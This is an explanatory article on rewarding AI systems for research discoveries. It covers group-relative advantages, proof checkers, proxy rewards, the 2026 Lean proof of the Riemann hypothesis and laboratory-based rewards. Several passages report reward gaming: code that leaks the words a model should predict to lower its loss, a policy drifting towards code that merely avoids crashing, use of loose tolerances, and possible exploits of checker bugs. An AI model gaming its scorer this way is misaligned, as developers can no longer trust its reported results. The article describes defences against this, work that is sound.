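# Rewarding AI systems for discoveries their designers could not have graded in advance

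## Why research cannot be graded against an answer key

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their builders, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a positive score for moving a mug towards the sink and a negative score for breaking it.

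AI companies now use the same method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business of building training tasks, trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's model o1. It learned from mathematics and programming problems that came with a solution or a test for checking one. Research questions usually have no known solution and no such test, so a developer who wants a model to get better at research by trial and error needs another way to score its attempts.

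### How scores change a model

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do next. The *environment designer* builds the task and decides how to score attempts. A *verifier* is a procedure that scores attempts automatically, such as a program that runs a set of tests. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase.

In each round of training, the policy receives a task and writes several attempts at it, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The verifier scores each attempt. The training algorithm then compares each score with the group's average, and the difference is called the *group-relative advantage*. The algorithm changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that attempts scoring above the average become more probable and those scoring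 below it become less probable.

Suppose the task is to propose a change to a chemical recipe, and the reward is the measured gain in yield, in percentage points. Four proposals produce gains of 2, 0, −1 and 3. The average is 1, and subtracting it from each gain gives the advantages in the third column below.

| Proposal | Measured gain | Advantage | Gain if every result were 7 points lower | Advantage |
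|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −7 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −8 | −2 |
| D | 3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Training pushes the policy towards proposals like D and, half as strongly, towards proposals like A. *VERPO* (2026), a paper on training with verifiers, uses this subtraction, and so does *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to propose improvements to others. Some versions, such as the one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also divide the result by the group's standard deviation (about 1.58 here). This turns +2 into roughly +1.26 and stops tasks with widely scattered scores from dominating the training.

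This arithmetic does not use the right answer. Nobody had to know whether 3 points is the most any recipe could gain, or what the best recipe looks like. Training needs a comparison between attempts, which is often available even when the right answer is unknown.

But a group-relative score ranks attempts without establishing that any of them was good. In the right-hand half of the table, all four proposals make the recipe worse, yet the advantages are the same as before, so the policy still moves towards D. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the round. This is why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least occasionally, say once in 64 or 128 tries.

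### Known answers, cheap tests, and neither

How hard it is to get a usable comparison depends on what the environment designer knows and what a test costs.

Grading is easiest when the designer already knows the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that made 16 attempts at each question. For each attempt, it earned one reward if the final answer matched the known one and another, equally weighted, if the response followed the required format. The designers placed no constraint on the reasoning before the answer. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some research-like tasks can be graded in the same way, such as rediscovering an established law, reproducing a published result, or analysing a dataset whose main findings are settled. These tasks are good practice, but their correct answers are already known.

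For some problems, the designer does not know the answer but can easily test a proposed one. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on one such problem at a time. One task was to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The reward was one divided by the running time, or zero if the program failed its validity checks, so it could be computed without knowing the fastest possible kernel. On one type of chip, the trained model's best kernel ran in 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call any candidate that beats the best known score a discovery, so identifying one requires a previous record but no answer key. Other problems of this kind include algorithm design, mathematical constructions that tighten a known bound, and formal proofs, which a proof checker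 can accept or reject line by line.

In the remaining case, the designer doesn't know the answer and can't easily test a proposal. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Much of medicine, biology and materials science is like this.

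*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two problems in this last case. A drug candidate has a clear standard of success, but finding out whether it meets that standard takes years. A new concept may have no standard at all when someone first proposes it. "Entropy" and "gene" proved their worth through later theories and technologies that people could not have described without them. More money and patience would solve the drug problem, but they would not make it possible to score a new concept on the day it appears.

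Whether testing is cheap or expensive also depends on the number of tests. Lin and colleagues work on a kind of research that has a clear measure, which is whether a change to a language model's training recipe lowers its prediction error. One experiment takes about 45 hours on a high-end chip, which a research group can easily afford. But reinforcement learning needs 100 updates, each with 32 starting points and 8 proposals per starting point. That makes 25,600 experiments, which Lin and colleagues estimate would cost more than $16 million. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used 25,600 attempts on a problem, but a typical run cost them around $500.

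### Late, expensive and noisy verdicts

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and it shows how good the solution is rather than only whether it passes. Timing a kernel has all five, while a clinical trial has perhaps two. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four co-authors, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where a check costs almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

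Waiting until the end to grade a research project also makes it hard to assign credit, because the project involves hundreds of decisions and a single verdict does not show which of them led to it. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) addresses this by scoring every turn of a data analysis for verifiable progress towards the findings. This is feasible when a program can verify the intermediate steps, but much less so when a step is a hunch about which protein to look at.

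Measurement noise can make the worse of two proposals score higher. In the chemical recipe example, suppose each measurement has a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If proposal A is truly 2 points better than proposal B, B will still score higher in about one comparison in four, and each time it does, training pushes the policy the wrong way. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many measurements.

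The importance of a discovery may also take decades to show. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched the citation histories of 22 million papers for work that was neglected and then suddenly became widely cited. They found no sharp line between such papers and ordinary ones, and many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication. Examples include Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper on quantum mechanics and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, whose citations took off only after more than a century. Citations are a crude measure of importance, but any reward that a developer could collect within a year of publication would have marked these papers as failures.

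Something similar happens within a single training run. *CURIO* (2026), which adds a curiosity signal to reinforcement learning, observes that training on current reward concentrates the policy on whatever already works. The policy tries low-scoring approaches less often, so it may never refine a promising one enough to show its worth.

### Rewarding results and rewarding conduct

A well-chosen experiment can fail. Suppose a biologist tests a plausible drug target with proper controls and finds no effect, which is useful to know. Another skips the controls and gets a spectacular effect from a contaminated sample. A reward for positive results would favor the second biologist. A designer might reward the *result* of an experiment or its *conduct*, meaning whether the question was worth asking, whether the test could have proved the idea wrong, and whether the conclusion followed from the data.

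In human science, a publishing model called Registered Reports rewards researchers for how they plan a study rather than for what it finds. A journal accepts the study based on its question and method before anyone has collected the data. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 such reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets, in which 56% of the main outcomes in the Registered Reports were negative, against 4% in the ordinary articles. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing the format for their riskier ideas, but it is hard to believe that researchers ordinarily guess right 96% of the time.

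Averaging over many attempts can remove luck from result-based rewards, but it leaves systematic error untouched. If careful work succeeds more often than careless work, it is reasonable to hope that it will collect more reward over 25,600 attempts, though not over thirty. But if skipping the controls reliably produces apparent successes, extra attempts train the policy to skip them sooner. Smaldino and McElreath made this argument about people in *The natural selection of bad science*, using a simulation in which laboratories compete and the successful ones spread. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* summarises the central finding, which is that incentives to publish more can lower the quality of research and raise the rate of false discoveries, whatever individual researchers intend. Reinforcement learning is also a form of selection, so it can have the same effect without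 any intent to cut corners.

AI agents already get good-looking results from bad reasoning. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked coding agents whether the arrival times of light at a simulated detector could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. Three of the five agents that received the question without hints computed the share of light arriving early in each event's own time span. This separated the particles well at 10 metres (0.92 for electrons, 0.69 for muons), but at 25 metres the two values were identical. The agents attributed the difference to a sharp early burst from the electrons, although their own data, properly cut, showed that the muons produced the sharper burst. A verifier that checked the separation at 10 metres would have given full reward. Eulig counted seven such cases across all 28 runs, a small sample from one physics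 task.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined over 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records they analysed, the agent gathered a piece of evidence and then didn't use it. The agent revised a belief because a test had contradicted it in only 26%. These percentages deserve some caution, because a language model did the labelling and the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) are all well behind today's best. But the argument for scoring an agent's conduct doesn't depend on the exact percentages, since a score for the final answer alone cannot distinguish an agent that used its evidence from one that ignored it and got lucky.

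Scoring conduct has an obvious difficulty, though. Someone or something has to judge it, and a policy can learn to look careful.

### Proxy rewards and overoptimisation

A *proxy reward* is a score used in place of the real goal when that goal is too slow, costly or vague to measure. Early citations can stand in for importance, a reaction in a dish for a cure, and a reviewer's mark for good science. Dharna and colleagues use the standard example of the household robot. A designer who wants a tidy house rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter, and the robot can score well by hiding things under the table.

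*Overoptimisation* means raising a proxy reward so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. It can happen without a flagrant trick like the robot's, because every proxy overrates some attempts and underrates others. If a proposal worth 3 is scored 3 and another worth 2 is mistakenly scored 4, training favours the worse one. Early in training, such errors hardly matter, because the attempts differ so much in real quality that high scores mostly go to good ones. Later, when the policy has picked up most of the real improvements, more of the difference between high and middling scores comes from error, and training continues to reinforce it.

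Gao and colleagues studied the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), treating it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. They used a large model's judgements to represent true quality and trained smaller models to imitate them. As optimisation against the smaller models continued, true quality rose, flattened and then fell. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation is safe. In their analysis, the useful amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of judgements behind the proxy, so each tenfold increase in judgements adds the same fixed amount. Both papers deal with ordinary chatbot answers, but Lin and colleagues found the same problem with predicted experimental results.

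For this reason, DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned scoring models for its reasoning tasks, but this works only where a rule can test for success. For the rest of research, developers have tried several sources of reward. Computer checks, such as proof checkers and timed programs, give the clearest scores but cover the narrowest range of questions. Physical experiments, increasingly run in automated laboratories, cover more questions but cost much more per attempt. Some developers reward the agent for accurately predicting results before they arrive, or for choosing experiments that reduce uncertainty. To save most of the cost of experiments, Lin and colleagues use a second model to predict how each proposal would turn out, and occasionally run some of the highest-rated proposals to correct the predictions. Others train agents against a model of peer review, but *Autonomous Research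 Agents* (2026) warns that the reviewer's biases then become the agent's objective. Others build simulated laboratories. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), for example, hides a fact in each of its invented worlds and scores the agent's final answer against it, which provides an answer key but limits the agent to questions that somebody has already answered.

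## Unknown answers that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest examples of unanswered questions whose answers a computer can test. In 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, and for many of them a computer checked every step of the argument.

### How a proof checker gives a score

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes down the statement and then the steps: the first number is 2k for some whole number k, the second is 2m, so the sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m) and is therefore even. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The kernel is very different from a language model, as Hindustan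 Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. It applies fixed rules of logic and does no statistical guessing, so using it to check another program's work isn't circular.

A training environment can give a reward of 1 when the kernel accepts a proof and 0 otherwise. The designer has to supply the statement but doesn't need to have a proof of it. The designer also doesn't need to know whether the statement is true, because the task can reward a proof of its negation as well.

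On hard problems, a score of 0 or 1 often gives the model nothing to learn from, because every attempt fails. In 2022, Polu, Han and Sutskever at OpenAI addressed this by starting with easier statements when they trained a language model to write Lean proofs of school olympiad problems. According to *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, each new proof the model found became training data, and the improved model could then prove harder statements.

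### The Riemann hypothesis, from statement to check

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

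The statement is much shorter, and Mathlib already contained it. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement would be false if it didn't exclude the negative even integers, because the zeta function is zero at −2. It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no natural value at 1.

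*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports checks from the day of the announcement. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors. Sutherland next listed every axiom the result depended on, since a dishonest prover could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Independently written kernels then checked the entire proof. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

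Alpöge's 17 million lines of code might still have proved something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate file that contained Mathlib's statement and imported only Mathlib, and two programs compared that statement with the theorem the code proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, confirmed that the two statements were identical and that the proof was correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports rerunning the main checks at the University of Waterloo, also without errors. The question had been open for 167 years, and grading the answer took about a day, most of it spent setting up the checks and waiting for files to compile.

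Proof checkers are software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but wrote con-leche partly as a safeguard, with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers also worked on an inert export of Alpöge's proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Both precautions would matter more in reinforcement learning, where a policy writes the files and is rewarded for every one that passes.

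A passing score also leaves a lot unexplained. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof for human readers, with help from several AI models. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further claims, but readers still have to go to the Lean code for the proofs of those claims.

### Hundreds of results at once

The Riemann hypothesis is a single success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 does, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. An internal model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 of them, or roughly 9%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results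 from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, whereas OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow had used a large swarm of agents.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release in its first days. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. One paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, by showing that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region that narrowed further up the complex plane. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof.

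Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days, none of which had a complete Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. This is the expected pattern if checking works, but three cases are weak evidence. If the three had been chosen at random, there would still be about a one in five chance that none had a complete Lean proof.

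It is less clear how much of this ability came from training on checked proofs. Polu and colleagues did train on them, but OpenAI's announcement of the October results does not describe the rewards behind the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* mentions an earlier company statement that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. The problems may have been part of the training, or the model may simply have been in training for only a few weeks when it solved them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers a different set of results, reports that the company's system generated the arguments and staff helped to formalise them in Lean, so in that case, at least, Lean was used to check finished work. Mint's account of the Riemann proof describes months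 of collaboration between Alpöge and Claude but not Claude's training. The mathematics of 2026 is therefore strong evidence that a computer can grade answers nobody knew, but much weaker evidence that rewards from such grading taught the models to find them.

### Scoring constructions nobody has seen

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, but for some mathematical problems a program can also measure how good an answer is. One example is the minimum overlap problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955. It involves dividing the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B, and subtracting every member of B from every member of A. The aim is to choose the groups so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible.

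With the numbers 1 to 4, taking A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice. Taking A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3} gives −1, −2, 2 and 1, once each, which is better. When n is very large, the smallest possible count is a fixed fraction of n, but nobody knows the exact fraction. Human mathematicians had shown that it lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

Any pattern for dividing the numbers proves an upper bound on the fraction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had their model write programs that construct such patterns. A scorer checks that each pattern obeys the rules and calculates its bound. The reward is one divided by that bound, so a tighter bound gets a higher reward. The model's best pattern is asymmetric and has 600 pieces, compared with 95 in the symmetric pattern that held the previous record.

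That record belonged to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches without training. It stores earlier attempts and their scores, and puts selected ones into the prompt for the next attempt. Its language model is *frozen*, meaning that its weights do not change, so it can learn only from its prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the search and also updated the weights after each batch of attempts. They compared the result with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without the extra training.

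| Method | Do the weights change? | Overlap bound (lower is better) | Kernel running time on an H100 chip (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | 0.380927 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve | No | 0.380924 | – |
| 25,600 independent attempts | No | 0.380906 | 5,390 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Yes | 0.380876 | 1,161 |

On the graphics-chip task, the independent attempts fell far short of the human record that the trained model beat. On the overlap problem, the independent attempts already beat AlphaEvolve, which used older models, so training accounts for only the last part of the improvement. On another problem, an autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve's bound remained the best.

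### When the score is a measurement

A computer can also score an idea by trying it out, for example by training a language model with a changed recipe and measuring the result. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. One model proposes an idea in ordinary language, and another turns it into changes to a working program. The system then finds available graphics chips, runs the experiment and returns the score.

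Si and colleagues set the model two tasks. The first was to improve a reinforcement learning method that teaches a small language model mathematics, and the score was the small model's accuracy on a set of test problems. The second was to speed up the training of a different small language model from scratch. Each idea got 25 minutes of training, and the reward was one divided by the resulting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Using training runs to compute rewards takes a lot of computing power, even with models this small. A single round of reinforcement learning on the second task tested 128 ideas at once on eight chips each, or 1,024 chips in total.

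The first experiments used search with frozen models from late 2025. In each of ten rounds, a model received earlier ideas with their scores, then wrote some variations on the successful ones and some new proposals. On the mathematics task, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same assignment. On the speed task, the best recipe cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on, while the other two models levelled off early.

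Then they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with the measured score as the reward. The ideas' mean accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and their mean reward on the speed task rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best idea in each round showed no upward trend on either task.

The policy had learned to favour ideas whose code was less likely to crash, because a crash received zero reward. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning crashed more often, and the reasoning became shorter as training went on. At the start of training on the speed task, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. Si and colleagues tried several remedies, such as penalising ideas that resembled each other, but saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped those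 runs early.

In the speed task, the unmodified recipe had a loss of 3.255, which corresponds to a reward of 0.307, and the best idea from the whole search had a loss of 3.141, or a reward of 0.318. An idea that runs and changes nothing therefore earns 0.307 more than one that crashes, while the best idea earns only 0.011 more than the unmodified recipe. The share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%, which would have raised the mean reward from 0.194 to 0.246 even if every idea that ran had merely matched the original recipe. The averages are compatible with a policy that learned to write code that runs and very little else.

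### Rewarding the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score because a chatbot or a robot has to perform well every time, but a discovery only has to happen once. Suppose the record on a problem is 10. A cautious policy scores 6 on every attempt. A bold one scores 2 on 95% of its attempts and 12 on the other 5%, for an average of 2.5. In 100 attempts, the cautious policy never beats the record, while the bold one has a 99.4% chance of beating it at least once. Training to raise the average would still turn the bold policy into the cautious one.

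Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed the training objective to favour the highest scores. Their method replaces an attempt's reward R with e^(βR), where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the top scores dominate. It then divides this value by the group's average of e^(βR) and subtracts 1 to get the advantage. A further term, left out here, stops the policy from drifting too far from the original model. The table applies the formula to the four chemical recipes from the previous section.

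| Proposal | Measured gain | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with β = 1 | Advantage with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | +0.02 | −0.52 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −0.86 | −0.99 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| D | 3 | +2 | +1.79 | +2.51 |

With β = 1, training barely reinforces proposal A, and with β = 2 it pushes the policy away from A, even though A is a good recipe. As β grows, only the best attempt counts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made training unstable early on, while a small β left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny, so their method adjusts β during training.

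Most attempts start from an earlier solution, which the method chooses partly by the best result it has led to so far. Older methods used the average result. The method also gives a bonus to rarely used solutions, which keeps the search from settling on a few.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether this objective would have made the experiment by Si and colleagues succeed. They used different models and tasks, and Si and colleagues' policy always started from the same original program, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues let theirs build on its own earlier work. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap in results.

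Rewarding the highest score also makes scoring errors more harmful. If one attempt in a thousand gets an absurdly high score because of a fault in the scorer, the average may barely change, but a method that searches for the highest score will find that attempt and build on it.

### Loose scorers and misstated questions

Si and colleagues ran into such faults while developing the speed task. A language model should predict each word from the words before it. Several times, an AI-written change to the model's attention mechanism, the part that draws on other words in the text, gave the model access to the words it was supposed to predict. This lowers the measured loss without improving the model. Si and colleagues prevented this by keeping the settings of the final test fixed and having the model predict one word fragment at a time, so that no later words were available. For the mathematics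 task, they kept the scoring code in a separate file that the system could not change.

A scorer can also be loose even when the policy doesn't cheat outright. Yuksekgonul and colleagues rewarded graphics-chip programs for speed, as long as the results stayed within a stated tolerance. The policy used that tolerance in its fastest programs, which store some intermediate numbers at 16-bit precision. The competition's organisers confirmed that the rules allowed this, but warned that it could make calculations numerically unstable in full-scale use.

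The overlap problem is safer because a program can check every point where the overlap could be highest. The overlap of a step function changes in a straight line between the edges of its steps, so its highest value must lie at one of a finite number of points. If the policy could submit arbitrary curves and the scorer sampled them at a thousand points, a curve with a narrow spike between two of those points could earn a record score without proving anything.

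Formal proofs have a similar weakness, because the formal statement may not match the intended problem. Discussing the 2022 olympiad prover in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, Bailey and Polu (2022) identified a one-letter error in a problem involving two functions, f and g. A line that should have defined g described f instead. Lean will still accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. In the worst case, an error makes the assumptions contradict each other, and then any conclusion can be proved in a few lines. A policy in training would get its easiest rewards from statements with such contradictions.

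The risk that a formal statement doesn't match the original problem depends on how much of the statement is new. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. They were not worried about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A problem about objects that Mathlib does not yet contain needs new definitions, and each one could contain a mistake.

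Even a perfect checker gives the same reward for a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a policy that could pick its own statements would do best by picking trivial ones. So far people have chosen most of the problems. OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems, and Quanta Magazine observes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come on questions that Erdős posed decades ago. The economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no demonstration yet that AI is better than people at coming up with conjectures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure the significance of a discovery by how far it beats the previous record. That works for ranking attempts at one problem, but it cannot show whether an improvement of 0.000048 in the overlap bound matters more than a faster graphics program.

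### Five problems in materials science

In November 2026 Discovered Materials, a San Francisco company that uses AI to look for new chip materials, offered $1 million in prizes for solving five open problems. The largest prize, $400,000, is for a theory of superconductivity in cuprates, a family of copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures. Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* lists the other four. One is for a theory of why light changes the behaviour of materials, particularly their superconductivity. The other three are for numerical methods to predict the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, to relate a material's grain structure to how it conducts heat, and to improve density functional theory, a standard technique for modelling atoms and molecules.

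Before announcing the prizes, the company tried the problems on leading AI models. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the agents had internet access and worked on each problem for several days without much headway. Advaith Sridhar, a co-founder, says the difficulty lies partly in the questions, because in materials science it is harder to state a problem so precisely that the answer is yes or no. The company had to recruit a group of academics to define the problems. It will pay only for solutions that meet set scientific criteria, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million*.

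Five failures are weak evidence that AI does worse at materials science than at mathematics. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried in October. At that rate, it would fail on five problems in a row about 61% of the time. In its account, the company also does not name the models or say how much computing power they used.

A computer could grade a numerical method by comparing its predictions with existing measurements, although a policy rewarded this way could learn to fit those measurements and still fail on new materials. A theory of cuprate superconductivity is harder to grade, because several theories may explain what physicists have already observed. To choose between them, someone has to find a case where their predictions differ, make the sample and measure it.

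## Laboratory experiments as the source of reward

Periodic Labs, a Californian company founded in 2025, wants robots to make and measure materials often enough for the results to train a model. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led a Google DeepMind project that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. Their long-term goal is to discover a high-temperature superconductor.

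Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a June 2026 profile, compares the plan with ChatGPT's training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a reward that imitated people's preferences between answers, and Periodic intends to use physical measurements instead. Fedus describes this as "experiment in the loop, and that becomes our reward function". An *experiment in the loop* is one that the agent proposed and whose result goes back to the agent or helps train it.

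### From a recipe to a number

Periodic's first laboratory makes materials by powder synthesis, which means mixing powders in chosen proportions and heating them until they react. Chemists can make many superconductors and magnets this way. The method is also fairly easy to automate, and Çubuk compares the dexterity it requires to that of coffee-making robots in airports.

Suppose the model proposes a recipe for yttrium barium copper oxide, a superconductor known since 1987. A search for an unknown compound would follow the same steps. The recipe specifies a furnace temperature, say 940°C, and three starting powders, or *precursors*: yttrium oxide, barium carbonate and copper oxide, in a molar ratio of 1:4:6. In Periodic's plan, the model reads the literature and runs quantum-mechanical simulations to narrow the options before proposing a recipe.

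Software converts the ratio in a recipe into weights and other instructions that a robot can follow. For a 10-gram batch, the instructions specify 1.51 grams of yttrium oxide, 5.29 of barium carbonate and 3.20 of copper oxide, followed by a grinding time and a furnace programme with heating and cooling rates. The software also has to reject recipes that the equipment can't carry out, and the environment designer has to decide what score to give them. If they score zero, as crashes did in the experiments by Si and colleagues, the policy may mainly learn to write feasible recipes.

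The robots then mix, grind and heat the powders and pass the product to an instrument, usually an X-ray diffractometer. Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers, and X-rays reflecting off successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles. If the layers are a distance d apart and the X-rays have wavelength λ, the first such angle θ, measured between the beam and the layers, satisfies λ = 2d sin θ. With a common laboratory source (λ = 1.54 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), layers 3.00 ångströms apart produce a peak where the beam has turned by 29.8°, and layers 3.05 ångströms apart produce one at 29.3°. A crystal has many sets of layers, so each compound has its own pattern of peaks.

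The product of a furnace run is rarely pure. It may contain leftover barium carbonate, or a green compound of the same elements in the wrong proportions, and the patterns of these substances overlap. An analysis program searches for the mixture of known patterns that best reproduces the measured curve, and from this estimates how much of each compound is present. If the estimate is that 81% of the powder is the intended superconductor, the laboratory can use that percentage as the reward. The analysis is easy to get wrong. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper from an automated laboratory, the A-Lab, that needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the dozens of materials it reported were really new.

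Purity is a sensible reward for learning to make a compound whose structure has already been predicted, but it doesn't distinguish better superconductors from worse ones. The designer could instead cool each sample and base the reward on the temperature at which its electrical resistance vanishes. But most new compounds never become superconducting, so nearly every sample would score zero and the policy would have little to learn from.

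### What happens to the result

Suppose the laboratory tries the recipe at 880, 910, 940 and 970°C, and the powders contain 55%, 68%, 81% and 60% of the intended compound. If these percentages are the rewards, the average is 66 and the group-relative advantages are −11, +2, +15 and −6. Training adjusts the policy's weights so that it proposes temperatures near 940°C more often.

If the model is frozen, the four temperatures and results go into its context instead. From those four furnace runs, a capable model can infer that purity peaks around 940°C and propose 930 and 950 next, while the reinforcement learning runs in the previous section needed thousands of attempts. But the frozen model behaves as it did before when it starts its next *campaign*, a series of experiments on one question in which earlier results guide each choice. Someone would have to put the old records into its context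 again, whereas a policy that has learned through its weights keeps what it learned.

Laboratory data can also change a model's weights without serving as a reward. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. The company Periodic plans to continue this training on its own simulations and measurements, a step Contrary Research calls mid-training. This can teach the model facts that were never on the internet, but it doesn't involve scoring the model's proposals.

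### Periodic Neon

Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, in mid-September 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) that the model has about a trillion parameters and that Periodic post-trained it on data from its own laboratory. Neon interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, and it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark.

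In the powder example, Neon would analyze the measured curve to work out which compounds the furnace has produced. This is much narrower than discovering materials, which also requires deciding what to make and finding a way to make it. It is still a useful place to start. In an interview that 机器之心 recounts, Fedus says that soon after the laboratory began operating, its scientists and engineers complained that they couldn't make sense of so much data and needed help.

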